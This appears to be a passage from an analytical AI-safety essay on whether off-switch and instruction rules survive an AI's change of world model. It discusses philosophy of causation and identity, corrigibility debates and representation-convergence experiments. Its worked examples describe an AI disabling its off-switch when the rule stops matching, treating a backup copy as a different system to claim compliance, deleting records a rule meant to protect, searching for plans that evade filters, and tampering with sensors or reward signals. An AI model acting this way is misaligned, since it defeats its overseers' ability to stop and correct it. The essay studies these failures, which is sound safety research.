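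Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point about frames to every part of the concept of agency. They start from a definition common in philosophy and biology, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that applying any of these conditions first requires some further choice.

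The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a man's stick can count as part of the man or part of his surroundings, depending on what he is doing with it. Similarly, an AI's random-number generator, its notes in a database and the programs it has launched might each count as part of the AI or part of its surroundings. A shutdown button that stops the whole agent under a narrow boundary stops only part of it under a wide one. Someone also has to choose the variables of a causal model before we can say that a bird is the source of its own flapping but a wall hit by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its own collapse.

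It is just as hard to say whether a system has a goal. Abel and colleagues note that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can pass for one whose goal is 20°, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. The same problem arises formally when researchers infer goals from behaviour, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Whether a system is adaptive also depends on the definition. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

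Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition and proof to later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which may be a stronger claim than they need. They also mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful, and a principle like that would rule out some frames. Something can also depend on a frame and still be real. A car's speed does, and speed limits work because drivers and police both measure speed relative to the road. The problem for a safety rule is that nothing guarantees an AI with a new world model will identify agents using the same frame as its builders.

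Other formal accounts define agents differently. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), the test is whether an observer can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as those of something solving a planning problem with incomplete information. Even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing the world, although its "actions" exist only in the interpretation. This test would ignore how the machine came into being, which for Kenton and colleagues decides whether a thermostat is an agent. An AI could adopt either account without making a mistake about any particular machine, but what a rule about "agents" covered would depend on which account it adopted.

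### Whether the press causes the stop

In his 1912 presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, Bertrand Russell argued that physics had stopped looking for causes because there are none. He called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" that survives only because people wrongly suppose it does no harm. Price returned to the subject in *Where would we be without counterfactuals?*, a lecture for the address's centenary.

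In *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*, Russell bases the argument on the form that laws take in an advanced science. He says that when bodies attract each other by gravity, nothing can be called a cause or an effect, and "there is merely a formula". From the bodies' positions at two instants, the formula lets us calculate their positions at any other instant, earlier or later.

A ball thrown straight up illustrates this. If gravity is 10 metres per second squared and the ball is at height 0 at time 0 and again 2 seconds later, its height in metres at time t is 10t − 5t². It is at 5 metres after 1 second and, if there is a well to fall into, at −15 metres after 3 seconds. If it came up out of the same well, it was also at −15 metres one second before time 0. The formula works equally well forwards and backwards in time, and nothing in it shows that the earlier heights produce the later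 ones. In Russell's terms, the future "determines" the past just as the past determines the future.

A model of the factory in this style would represent the button, the wire and the motors as a pattern of matter whose state at one time is a function of its state at others. It would predict the motors perfectly, and someone could also use it to calculate from the stopped motors that the button had been pressed. But it would contain no causal link from the press to the stopped motors for a rule to protect.

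Russell did leave room for everyday causes. When one event regularly follows another, the pair forms what he calls a practically isolated system, meaning that nothing likely to happen in the rest of the universe would upset the regularity by more than a margin set in advance. The earth is isolated in this way for falling bodies but not for tides. Russell considered it good fortune when such a regularity holds. Pressing a shutdown button is followed by the machine stopping as long as the wire is sound and no spare battery cuts in, and a capable AI that wants to keep running is the kind of outside influence that could break this regularity.

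The historian and philosopher of science John Norton (2003) reached a milder conclusion in *Causation as Folk Science*. He argues that a general principle of causality is an empty label that any theory can claim unless it restricts what the sciences can say, and that every serious restriction so far has failed. Newton thought it absurd that one body should act on another across a vacuum, but after centuries without a mechanism for gravity, physicists accepted that bodies do act this way. In quantum theory, the present state no longer fixes what happens next. For example, the theory gives only a probability of one half that a radium-221 atom will decay in the next 30 seconds.

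Some philosophers retreated to the view that causes merely raise the probability of their effects. Norton's reply is an example from ordinary Newtonian mechanics in which even the probabilities are missing. A point-sized mass rests on the exact top of a frictionless dome. Norton gives the dome a shape for which the outward force on the mass, at distance r from the top along the surface, is √r. For a mass of one unit, Newton's second law then reads

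d²r/dt² = √r

One solution is r = 0 for all time, so the mass never moves. But for any time T, the mass can also sit still until T and then slide off in any direction, following r = (t − T)⁴/144. Differentiating that twice gives (t − T)²/12, which is the square root of r, as the law requires. Nothing happens at T to set the mass moving, and the theory gives no probability for when it will move. Norton makes this easier to accept by running the motion backwards. Somebody at the rim could push the mass up with just enough speed for it to come to rest at the top, and the reverse of any motion that satisfies Newton's laws also satisfies them.

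Real domes have friction and blunt tops, so no off-switch will fail this way. The example still shows that Newtonian mechanics does not guarantee that every event has a cause.

The other half of Norton's paper is more useful for thinking about off-switches. He compares causes with caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought heat was. Heat is a disorderly form of energy, but when none of it turns into work, as when it spreads along a metal bar, it behaves like a fluid that can't be created or destroyed. In general relativity, gravity is likewise not a force, but in the weak gravity of the solar system it behaves like one. Norton thinks causes are real to the same degree, in that under suitable conditions the world behaves as if causes governed it.

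An agent with the rule "never let any heat disappear" would manage with the metal bar but fail with a steam engine, which turns heat into work. On Norton's view, "never break the causal link between the button and the motors" is the same sort of rule. It works under certain conditions, and someone has to know where they end. He doubts that anyone can say in general where the orderly, causal part of science stops.

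Philosophers who defend causes usually do so from the standpoint of someone who has to act. Nancy Cartwright agreed with Russell about physics, but replied that people need causal information to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. Lange and Kording (2025) take the same side in *Causality in the human niche*. They call a model causal if it treats intervening on a thing differently from observing it.

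Suppose a lamp beside the robot's button lights up whenever someone presses the button to stop the motors. The probability that the motors are stopping, given that the lamp is lit, is close to 1. But if an engineer lights the lamp with a spare battery, the motors keep running. The probability of a stop when someone *makes* the lamp light, which causal modellers write with the operator do(·), is therefore close to 0. A system that wanted the motors to stop and could not tell these two probabilities apart would waste time lighting the lamp.

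This reply is strong for any AI that acts, because the AI will need some such distinction for its own actions. But a safety rule requires more. Lange and Kording describe causality as "operational, contextual, and subjective", and allow that a causal model may depend on the agent's goals, perspective and available actions. The AI has a reason to model what happens when *it* intervenes, but the off-switch concerns what happens when the technician does. An AI that can rewire the panel may find it most useful to class her press of the switch with vibration, dust and the other disturbances that it takes into account.

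The *PhilPapers* entry on causal eliminativism describes a present-day descendant of Russell's view, in which causation is real but belongs to a higher level than fundamental physics. Both Norton and the defenders of intervention could probably accept that. However, the link between causation and agency complicates matters for the modest concepts. Russell suspected that people believe causes "operate" because they imagine them as being like their own will. Lange and Kording, who see no mistake in this, also explain causation by agents' ability to intervene, while Kenton and colleagues explain agents through causal experiments. These explanations are compatible, but they depend on each other, so a world model that dropped agents might make causes harder to recover, and vice versa. The requirements of an off-switch would then tend to fail together.

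### Whether the same system stops

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked what makes someone now the same person as someone later. In one of his cases, a man's body is dying, and surgeons transplant half of his brain into the body of each of his two brothers. Both of the people who wake up seem to remember his life, and both have his character. They cannot both be him, because then they would be the same person as each other, and they are two people. There is no reason to pick one of them. But it is also odd to say that he has died, because if only one transplant had worked, most people would accept that he had survived.

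Parfit concluded that the question "which one is he?" may have no answer beyond the facts already given. He thought that what matters is the connection of memory, character and intention between earlier and later people. Unlike identity, that connection can hold between one person and two later people at once, and it comes in degrees.

Surgeons cannot do this, but an operator can do something similar to a program with one command. Suppose an AI system runs on one server. At 11:59 a backup routine starts a complete copy on a second server, and at noon somebody presses the off button, which cuts power to the first. Both copies have the same record of everything up to 11:59. The builders' rule was that pressing the button must stop the system. One can say that the system has stopped and a different one is running, that it has not stopped at all, or that half of it has. On Parfit's view, these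 are different descriptions of the same facts. An AI that regarded the copy as a different system could therefore report that it had obeyed the rule without making a factual mistake.

Gradual change also makes persistence hard to define. Parfit imagines surgeons replacing a few of a man's cells, with slight changes to his memories and character, then a few more, until the result is a replica of Greta Garbo. The man clearly survives the smallest change and not the largest, but Parfit found it hard to believe that one cell in between makes the difference. AI developers also replace systems piecemeal, through new training, new tools and new stored memories. A user who told an assistant in March never to email her employer may by September be dealing with a system that has the same name but only a fifth of the memories and none of the original parameters.

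The principal can change in the same ways. Parfit gives the example of a club that stops meeting and, years later, starts again with some of the old members and the same name and rules. Someone could know all that and still ask whether it is the same club, and Parfit thinks the question would be empty. Now suppose an AI's principal is a hospital, which has told it never to delete patient records without the hospital's consent. The hospital splits into two, each with half the directors, and one consents to a deletion while the other refuses. A lawyer could settle whose consent counts by looking up the terms of the split, but those terms are a convention that people wrote for the purpose, and the AI's world model may contain no such convention.

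Parfit didn't claim that people don't exist, and nothing like his cases occurs in ordinary life. The human body replaces many of its cells over the years, but nobody doubts whose wrist is broken. Persistence is therefore a fairly safe assumption for injuries, and it is also safe for a robot with a single controller inside it. It is least safe for AI systems that run as software, because they can already divide without any change in our theory of physics.

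### A rule that lapses without an alarm

De Blanc's agent with the broken temperature goal couldn't evaluate its plans, and the atoms-only diamond maximizer planned for worlds that almost certainly do not exist. Such strange behaviour might attract attention, but a safety rule is usually only one part of a system's goal, and it can stop referring to anything while everything else goes on working.

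A prohibition such as "if something is an off-switch, do not disable it" applies only to things that meet its description. In logic, a rule of this form counts as satisfied when nothing meets the description, so if "off-switch" has no match in the new world model, every possible action complies.

Suppose a system gets a value of 10 if it finishes its work and leaves the switch alone, or 11 if it disables the switch and avoids interruptions. The penalty for breaking the rule is 100.

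| Plan | Rule intact | "Never disable an off-switch", no match | "There must be a working off-switch", no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 10 | −90 |
| Disable the switch | −89 | 11 | −89 |

With the rule intact, leaving the switch alone scores much higher than disabling it, so the system leaves it alone. When the prohibition no longer matches anything in the system's world model, the system disables the switch and its score rises from 10 to 11, which would look like a small improvement to anyone watching the score.

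The last column shows the same rule written as a demand. The system can find no working off-switch whatever it does, so it receives the penalty under both plans. The penalty therefore doesn't affect its choice, and it still disables the switch. In this example, a demand protects no better than a prohibition. But the system's score falls from 10 to −89, which an engineer could hardly miss, and that helps if people have the chance to step in.

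The accounts folder example shows how ordinary a silent failure could be. The user has asked the assistant to leave the files in that folder alone. Her company then moves all its documents into one database, and the assistant's model of the company's data no longer contains folders, only records and the links between them. When someone asks it to free space, it deletes the oldest records, including the accounts. A check for changes to the folder correctly reports no violations.

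Pärnpuu gives a reason why testing in advance may not catch such cases. A program that analyses gene sequences might discover something more fundamental than genes, and its programmers could not have tested it against a vocabulary that nobody yet had. The database is a milder case, since someone in the company knew about the move and could have thought of the rule.

Rules may also lapse in part, which seems more likely than a complete lapse. After the copy at 11:59, "the system" still matches the program on the first server. The rule still applies there and every test on that server succeeds, but the rule does not cover the second server.

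### What redescribing a thing leaves in place

The best answer to this is that describing a thing differently does not abolish it. The objection gets much of its force from treating "not fundamental" as "not there". Lange and Kording give two accounts of a broken vase. In the physical one, kinetic energy turns into local stress on impact, the stress exceeds the material's toughness, and cracks spread through a network of countless molecules. In the household one, the cat knocked it off the shelf. The physical account is more detailed, but the cat is still responsible. Likewise, the technician, her finger and the motors still exist after the AI adopts a better theory of matter. Norton insists on the same point about causes, and to the extent that Parfit explains persons by simpler facts, he doesn't deny that persons exist.

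Some of the work behind the objection also supports the reply. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement learning design in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed model of this design contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains one agent whose goal is the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both as accurate descriptions of the same system.

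But they also describe a third model, in which the critic is an agent and the actor is not. This model looks reasonable, but it leads to the false conclusion that the system is not trying to influence its reward. So a new description can include a thing and still hide the fact about it that matters for safety. Defenders of the reply have to show that the AI's new description will be harmless, and they would need some formal test of whether a detailed model still contains the simpler thing.

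They also have to explain why the AI would keep using the simpler concepts. Norton's physicists go back to Newtonian forces because even a planet's orbit is hard to derive from Einstein's theory. An AI with limited computing power would have the same reason to keep "button" and "stopped", and probably "person", since people are easier to predict as people than as molecules. "Entitled to press the button" could also survive, because it helps to predict who will complain when somebody presses it. An advanced AI is therefore fairly likely to possess the modest concepts in some form, at whatever level of detail is convenient for its work.

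An AI may keep a concept because it is convenient, but convenience doesn't give it a reason to keep applying its old rule to that concept, particularly if the rule gets in the way of its work. Physicists deliberately carried the evidence for Newton's forces over to the new theory because they wanted to keep that evidence. If the builders never considered what "the system" would mean once two copies of it were running, the AI can't settle what they meant by choosing one description over another.

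## The view that what matters is whether a concept depends on the mind that uses it

The argument for observable anchors and the objection to it both concern what a concept contains, such as how many terms it has or what it assumes about agents and causes. A third position concerns what determines the concept's boundary. If the environment alone determines it, as with "electron", very different minds should draw the boundary in much the same place, and a better world model should still be able to represent the concept. If the boundary also depends on the mind that draws it, as with "easy to understand", another mind may draw it elsewhere or have no use for the concept. On this view, modest concepts are wrongly separated from full human values, because corrigibility, which is counted as modest, may depend on the mind that uses it as heavily as human values do.

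### From electrons to "easy to understand"

Yudkowsky set out this position in 2024, in a comment on Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. Wentworth was looking for a single belief that, if changed, would give him Yudkowsky's expectations about AI, and he settled on the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that very different minds arrive at certain concepts because of how the world is structured. If the hypothesis is true, an advanced AI can translate most human concepts into its own world model without a very long description. If it is badly wrong, Wentworth expects modest goals to fail along with ambitious ones, because the AI could not faithfully represent what an instruction meant. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever its own nearest concept covered, which might include substitutes that take fewer resources to maintain and that we wouldn't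 call human. Wentworth thought there was a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky was right to reject the hypothesis.

Yudkowsky's reply was milder than this picture of him. In 2022 he had called the thinking of AI systems "utterly alien", but in the reply he expected some overlap with human concepts, to a degree that depends on the kind of concept. He expects the best match for concepts that only serve to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects a worse match for concepts about actions and affordances. An affordance is something an object allows an agent to do, as a staircase allows an adult to climb but not a robot on wheels. He expects the worst match for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them as well as on the environment.

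Yudkowsky's example of a concept that depends on the mind using it is "easy to understand". Whether a page of algebra is easy depends on the reader. An AI may have nothing that works like human effort, in which case it might lack the concept altogether. He suggests it might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He also says "easy to understand" may be general enough for some mapping to exist. But he calls both corrigibility and actual human values "heavily reflective", and he thinks most people miss this because they mistake the boundaries of these concepts for features of the environment.

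Another commenter, Eli Tyre, asked for examples. Someone offered "appealing" as a reflective concept and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as ordinary ones. Martin Randall objected to "marriage" because, after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say two people were never married, while Randall would say they were. But the priest and Randall could each write down a rule that a stranger could apply to any couple, whereas to apply "appealing", the stranger would need to know a good deal about the person it is supposed to appeal to.

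That information can be added, and much of the dispute is about whether the concept then still depends on the mind using it. A teacher can say "easy for a fourteen-year-old who has done a year of algebra", which anyone can check by giving the page to such students. The concept is reflective when the fourteen-year-old applies it to herself, but for everyone else it describes a fact about the environment. Ebenezer Dukakis argued in the same thread that if he met an intelligent alien species, he could learn to predict what it found easy, and even what it considered ethical, without the mental machinery he uses to reflect on himself. An AI might learn about people in the same way.

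Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether any two people would have the same trouble with each other's concepts, since their brains differ too. The reply was that they would, but much less, because human brains share an architecture. A person may judge a task by the willpower it takes, while an AI might judge it by the computing power it needs. So a concept can be more or less reflective, and the danger depends on how different the two minds are.

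Another commenter argued that there is a limit to how alien a dangerous AI could be. An AI that shared no concepts with people could not learn about electrons from human books, because it would not understand the books. It would have to rebuild science by experiment, perhaps over decades, and people could switch it off during that time. This is a reasonable argument against total failure of translation. The commenter added that an AI that understood human science could probably understand human values too. That doesn't follow on Yudkowsky's view, because he expects science to carry over best.

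### Where off-switches, instructions and injuries fall on the scale

Yudkowsky didn't rank the three modest concepts, so the placement here is ours. Each has parts at every level of his scale.

| Concept | Predicting the natural world | Actions and affordances | Reflective part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | The bone is broken | The person can no longer grip a cup | How much pain makes a bruise count |
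| Off-switch | The button is down and the voltage has dropped | Pressing it lets someone stop the machine | Which running programs the AI counts as itself |
| User's instruction | The characters that the user typed | The user wants somebody to do something | Which reading of the words seems natural |

Injury is closest to the electron end. Most serious injuries are changes in tissue that a mind with no experience of pain could describe, and only in mild cases does whether something counts as an injury depend on how it feels. An off-switch belongs in the middle, because it is defined as a control that lets somebody do something. The reflective part of the concept, which copies count as the system, depends on the AI's mind rather than on a human one.

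On this view, instructions are the most reflective. If a host asks a helper to clear the table before the guests arrive, the helper takes away the plates and doesn't sell the table. Both readings fit the words, but only one comes easily to mind, and which one does depends on the mind. A new assistant from another country might misread a few such requests, and an AI with a very different mind might misread more. This ranking is the reverse of the one based on observable anchors.

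Full human values spread across the scale as well. People want food, unbroken bodies and living relatives, and a mind very unlike ours could pick out all of these. They also want to be happy and to have some control over their own futures, which one commenter gave as examples of heavily reflective values. The same commenter contrasted these with the goal of a robot that only wants there to be less blue in the universe, which involves the robot itself only to the extent that it is blue. If Yudkowsky's scale is right, the safest concepts to rely on would be some of the simple safety concepts and some of the human values.

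### Whether corrigibility is reflective

Wentworth returned to Yudkowsky's comment about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" the way people do, and was puzzled that anyone would expect it to. He thought a model of people might still include what people find easy, and that builders could use that concept as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it. He also wants to use the first powerful AIs mainly for difficult science and engineering, where he thinks reflective concepts matter little.

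Wentworth disagreed about corrigibility, which he had come to think may not be reflective at all. Yudkowsky explains corrigibility by asking an AI to imagine building another AI while prone to errors, and to consider how it would want that second AI to behave. This exercise is very reflective, but a description can depend on the speaker even when the thing it describes does not. For example, "the mountain I can see from my kitchen" refers to a mountain that would be the same if the speaker moved house. Wentworth thinks the behaviour that Yudkowsky's exercise picks out might likewise be identifiable without any self-examination.

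His candidate comes from an essay he wrote with a colleague, *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). They imagine a cook who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. He wouldn't mind if the oven melted after the cake was done. But while he is out buying cocoa powder for it, he does mind if the oven melts or if he smashes the eggs in his hurry, because he still needs both. Buying cocoa is an instrumental goal, which he pursues only for the sake of the cake, so it comes with unstated limits on damaging anything the rest of the plan needs.

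In a restaurant these limits become broader. A chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so he avoids using up or breaking things that might be useful for many different dishes. He also works alongside other chefs, so he puts the eggs back where they will look for them or tells them where the eggs are. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost every dish, and he tries to keep them available to his colleagues. Wentworth and Lorell think these habits amount to much of what people mean by corrigibility. They suggest building an AI that has only goals of this limited kind and no final goal.

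If this view is right, a planning AI would need something like the concept of corrigibility to do its own work, because the parts of a plan must not undermine each other. It would therefore have reason to find the concept again in any new world model. This would protect the concept even if no distinctive sensor reading identified it and the AI knew nothing about human psychology.

Harms agreed that an agent will want its own subordinate parts to be corrigible, because it must be able to change or abandon a subgoal such as seeking money once that subgoal damages whatever the money was for. But he pointed out that the chefs in the story cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and he asked why the story had no restaurant owner. For him, the important question is whether an AI would keep acting like a limb of the people supervising it after it had become far more powerful than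 they are. He predicted that an agent with only instrumental goals would turn the universe into computers, robots and batteries, since these are useful for nearly everything.

One of the pair replied that the limits would forbid this wherever it interfered with other plans, and that others could easily use any batteries the agent did build. This commenter admitted that the idea was still a "hand-wavy mental picture" with no formal version. Another commenter proposed treating the limits as prices. Under this proposal, a powerful AI that could not plan every robot's movements together would charge itself for iron ore, robot-hours or the right to make noise, and corrigibility would mean respecting this system of virtual property. Harms mostly agreed but doubted that an AI could put a price on damage to its reputation in a civilization that reacts to everything it does.

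The restaurant example includes the idea of stopping on request, since a chef has to be ready to abandon a cake when the order is cancelled, but an off-switch also needs a rule for who may make the request. In the restaurant, the right to cancel comes from the goal that everyone shares. Without that goal, a technician's wish to stop the machine is one of many plans the AI should try not to disrupt, including the plans of people who want it to keep running. *Simplifying Corrigibility* makes a related point about motives. It argues that an AI that wants roughly what we want would naturally have nearly everything people want from corrigibility, except for not resisting modification, which it calls anti-natural. That exception is the part of corrigibility that an off-switch depends on most.

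### Predicting people requires some idea of what they want

Another reply in the 2024 thread starts from Yudkowsky's premise that human values depend on what goes on inside people. Everything people do depends on that too, so an AI that predicts elections or house prices has to predict people. Treating them as agents with goals takes little computation. An efficient world model should therefore contain variables for what people value. The commenter was less confident about the values people would reach after further reflection, but expected the model to contain those too. Someone watching a young cousin grow up can often guess what the cousin will care about as an adult, and finds the guess useful.

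One objector said that what people pursue often differs greatly from what they claim to value, so there is no single thing to represent. Lucius Bushnaq answered that a good predictor would represent both, since people's statements about their values affect what they do. Representing the ideal that someone is failing to put into words would help too, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. The objector accepted that an advanced AI would understand all this, but doubted that either kind of value would extend coherently to circumstances far outside human experience.

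The prediction argument weakens the case for modest concepts considerably. On Wentworth's account of the pointers problem, an AI might predict a lonely man's behaviour without any variable that matches loneliness. But if loneliness helps explain why he rings his sister every evening and why he stops when he gets a dog, an AI with limited computing power has a good reason to include it. "Lonely" and "button" would then both stay in the world model because they help the AI make predictions.

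Still, a model that predicts people's behaviour only needs to capture the values that affect that behaviour. The buyer of Wentworth's plaque, for example, will never know whether the technician removed it. She is equally pleased either way, so distinguishing the two outcomes doesn't help a model predict what she does. She could say that she wants the plaque to leave the solar system whether or not she ever finds out, and a good model would predict that she says this. But it would need to represent the value only as finely as it must to predict her words and actions.

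None of this makes the AI's goals depend on the concepts it represents. The commenter who made the prediction argument did not expect the AI's own values to resemble the human values in its model, but hoped researchers could learn to extract the human values from the model. Yudkowsky also treats this as a separate question. He doubts that current training methods can robustly make an AI pursue any target its builders intend, even when its world model contains a short description of that target, and he suspects that most of the disagreement is about this. Wentworth replied that he shares the doubt.

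### Concepts learned from human text

The thread was mostly about minds in general, but today's language models begin by learning to predict an enormous amount of human writing. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that this makes their concepts less alien than one might expect, because predicting human text requires a model to learn early on what people mean by words such as "honesty" and "helpfulness". Natural selection, by contrast, could not have given our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the essay shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, and speaks only for himself.

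Carlsmith mentions two other pieces of evidence. Researchers who look inside models often find features that people can interpret, although he warns that they may mostly report the ones they can recognize. Fairly simple training has produced assistants that behave reasonably well in situations they were not trained on. He complains that many pessimists count every strange episode as evidence that alignment is hard and ignore the long periods without one. He still finds it plausible that the motives of current systems would look quite strange if we understood them.

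If his point about text is correct, Yudkowsky's scale is less clear-cut. People write constantly about what they find boring, obvious or unfair, so a model that predicts their writing gets plenty of practice with the human versions of these reflective concepts. The training favours common concepts, whether or not the environment alone fixes them. It might even favour "unfair" over "off-switch", because far more people write about unfairness. But this advantage may not last, because human text ties the concepts to the world model that a system has while it trains on that text. A system that later learns mainly from its own experience could move away from them.

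Carlsmith also gives a reason to prefer modest goals that doesn't depend on which concepts survive intact. He accepts, as Soares does, that human values are fragile, but he thinks nobody has yet made an equally good argument that a slightly wrong version of corrigibility leads to disaster. In a December 2025 talk, he imagines a "shmonest" person, who refuses to tell a slightly different set of lies than an honest person does. People already differ in this way, and most of the time it does no harm. A modest concept might therefore still work even if a change of world model distorts it somewhat.

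A questioner at the talk raised the main difficulty, which is that two people can agree about all ordinary cases and then disagree sharply once one of them searches for very unusual options. Suppose an AI has a rule against disabling off-switches, and after a change of world model the rule fails to recognize one harmful plan in a thousand. If the AI comes across harmful plans only by chance, the rule stops 99.9% of them. But the AI needs only one plan that the rule allows, and if it searches through 10,000 variations of a plan to avoid interruption, it can expect to find about ten.

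Carlsmith answers that a rule can act as a filter on actions rather than a target. An honest person refuses to lie and doesn't look for the most honest sentence possible. He would expect odd results from searching for the most extreme example of a category, though he notes that ChatGPT just draws a cat when asked for the most cat-like picture possible. He concedes that an AI with strong long-term goals may search for a way round its filters, so the filters would also have to block enough of the neighbouring strategies. Whether a distorted modest concept is good enough then depends on how hard the rest of the system tries to get around it, which has little to do with how reflective the concept is.

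### What experiments on trained models can show

If the environment favours certain concepts, models trained separately on different data should come to represent the world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions, and inputs that the network treats as similar lie close together. Huh and colleagues reported that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances they assign between things become more similar. They suggested that all such models are approaching one shared statistical model of reality.

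The test uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, it finds the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counts how many picture-caption pairs appear in both lists. If a photograph of a lighthouse has three neighbours in common with its caption, it scores 0.3, and the final score is the average over all the pictures. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01, because each picture's ten neighbours come from 1,023 candidates.

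*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured. Several popular measures compare all the similarities between samples at once, and their scores rise with the number of dimensions even when two models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to score highly by luck.

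To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, so that each picture belonged to a random caption, and calculated the score again. They did this many times and found the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and anything below the threshold counts as zero. An original score of 0.135 with a threshold of 0.02 would become about 0.117.

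They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models this way. Before the correction, linear CKA, a standard whole-space measure, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. The correction reduced this to 0.45, while the neighbour test kept a correlation of about 0.85. They concluded that as models become more capable, they increasingly place the same things near each other, but not at the same distances.

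You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that this agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, they linked all 1,024 samples into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counted how many of the 1,023 links a vision model and a language model shared. The resulting scores closely tracked those from the neighbour test, with a rank correlation of 0.968 over the same 204 pairs.

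They then counted a shared link in full only if its length was also the same in both models. The weight of a link is exp(−|log a − log b| / t), where a and b are the two lengths, each relative to the typical scale of its own model, and t sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at t = 1, 39% at t = 0.1, and less than 0.01% at t = 0.01. The average agreement between models fell to 83% of its original level at t = 1, 35% at t = 0.1 and 5.5% at t = 0.01, and scores on the neighbour test fell almost identically. Some fall was certain, since the formula can only reduce the score. The advantage of larger models also faded as the tolerance got smaller, which is more telling.

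The most serious challenge concerns sample size. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that with only 1,024 pictures, two models may agree on a neighbour because nothing closer is available. When they expanded the search from the original set to 15 million samples, the agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour. But pairs of models of the same kind kept their agreement as the collection grew.

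Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision model matches it to another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car in any pose. Both matches are sensible. As the collection grew, agreement between the models stayed stable only when the neighbourhood grew with it, to 1% of all the samples. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organize the details differently. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions closed the gap. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) had already warned that most evidence for convergence was coarse, and that alignment is hardest where small differences in meaning matter. You and colleagues published after Koepke and colleagues but used the original 1,024 samples for their main test, so their result doesn't answer Koepke and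 colleagues' criticism.

Koepke and colleagues compare their result to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world consists of thermal gradients and a bat's of echoes, and the two may overlap very little. Koepke and colleagues also mention James Gibson, who held that perception depends on what an organism can do in its environment. Gibson's view is close to Yudkowsky's expectation about affordances, but the experiments compare pictures with text and don't test whether models with different abilities to act have different concepts.

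Shared broad categories fit the top of Yudkowsky's scale, where he expects AI and human concepts to match. The experiments don't test the lower parts, because the Wikipedia pictures show things like churches, beetles and ships, and an image encoder has no user, tasks or off-switch of its own to represent. People also chose what to photograph for the training data, so agreement between models may partly reflect those choices. An AI that gathered its own data might agree less.

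The results also don't separate modest concepts from values, because each score is an average over all the samples and could hide excellent agreement about injuries and none about fairness, or the reverse. The difference between broad categories and details doesn't settle the matter either. Two models might both group pictures of wounded people together and still disagree about the details that made injury difficult to define earlier, such as whether a bruise counts and whether the patient would have been worse without the treatment. People's dislike of suffering is also a broad category, and a model could share it while disagreeing about every hard case.

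These comparisons show whether finished models resemble each other, but a goal has to keep referring to the same thing as a single model changes. The trend with size is the nearest evidence, because a larger model in the same family is a rough stand-in for a later version of the same system, and larger models agree at least as well about broad groupings. To follow a single concept, researchers could use a crosscoder, which learns one common set of features for several snapshots of a model, or a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal numbers. If a probe for "the user has told the system to stop" still worked after further training and a probe for "this decision is unfair" did not, that would be evidence for modest concepts. The reverse result would count against them. If both probes failed only on cases that depend on how a person sees the situation, that would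 favour Yudkowsky's scale.

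## Whether an observable anchor protects the event or only the signal

The corridor agent could rely on its sensor because it had no way to get the reading "right end" without standing there. A more capable system can often change the reading directly by cutting a wire, turning a camera or editing its own log, and after that the reading no longer shows whether the event happened.

### Goals defined on sensor readings

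Builders who trust anchors could leave the outside world out of the goal altogether. De Blanc points out that a new model changes what an agent believes about its surroundings, but not which sequences of sensor readings it could receive. A utility function over those sequences therefore cannot suffer an ontological crisis. Let o be a whole sequence of readings, U(o) its utility, and P(o | a) the probability that the agent's world model gives to o if the agent takes action a. The expected utility of a is then

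Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all possible sequences o

When the agent adopts a better model, the probabilities P change, but U takes the same inputs as before and needs no rebinding. If a register records one bit per second, there are 2⁶⁰ possible one-minute sequences, whether the agent believes in classical atoms or quantum fields.

AIXI, the idealized agent from the diamond example, works this way. It tries to maximize the numbers it receives through a reward input. De Blanc notes that humans and other animals learn partly by a similar mechanism, but he rejects it for machines because a reward signal is only a proxy for what the builders want, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

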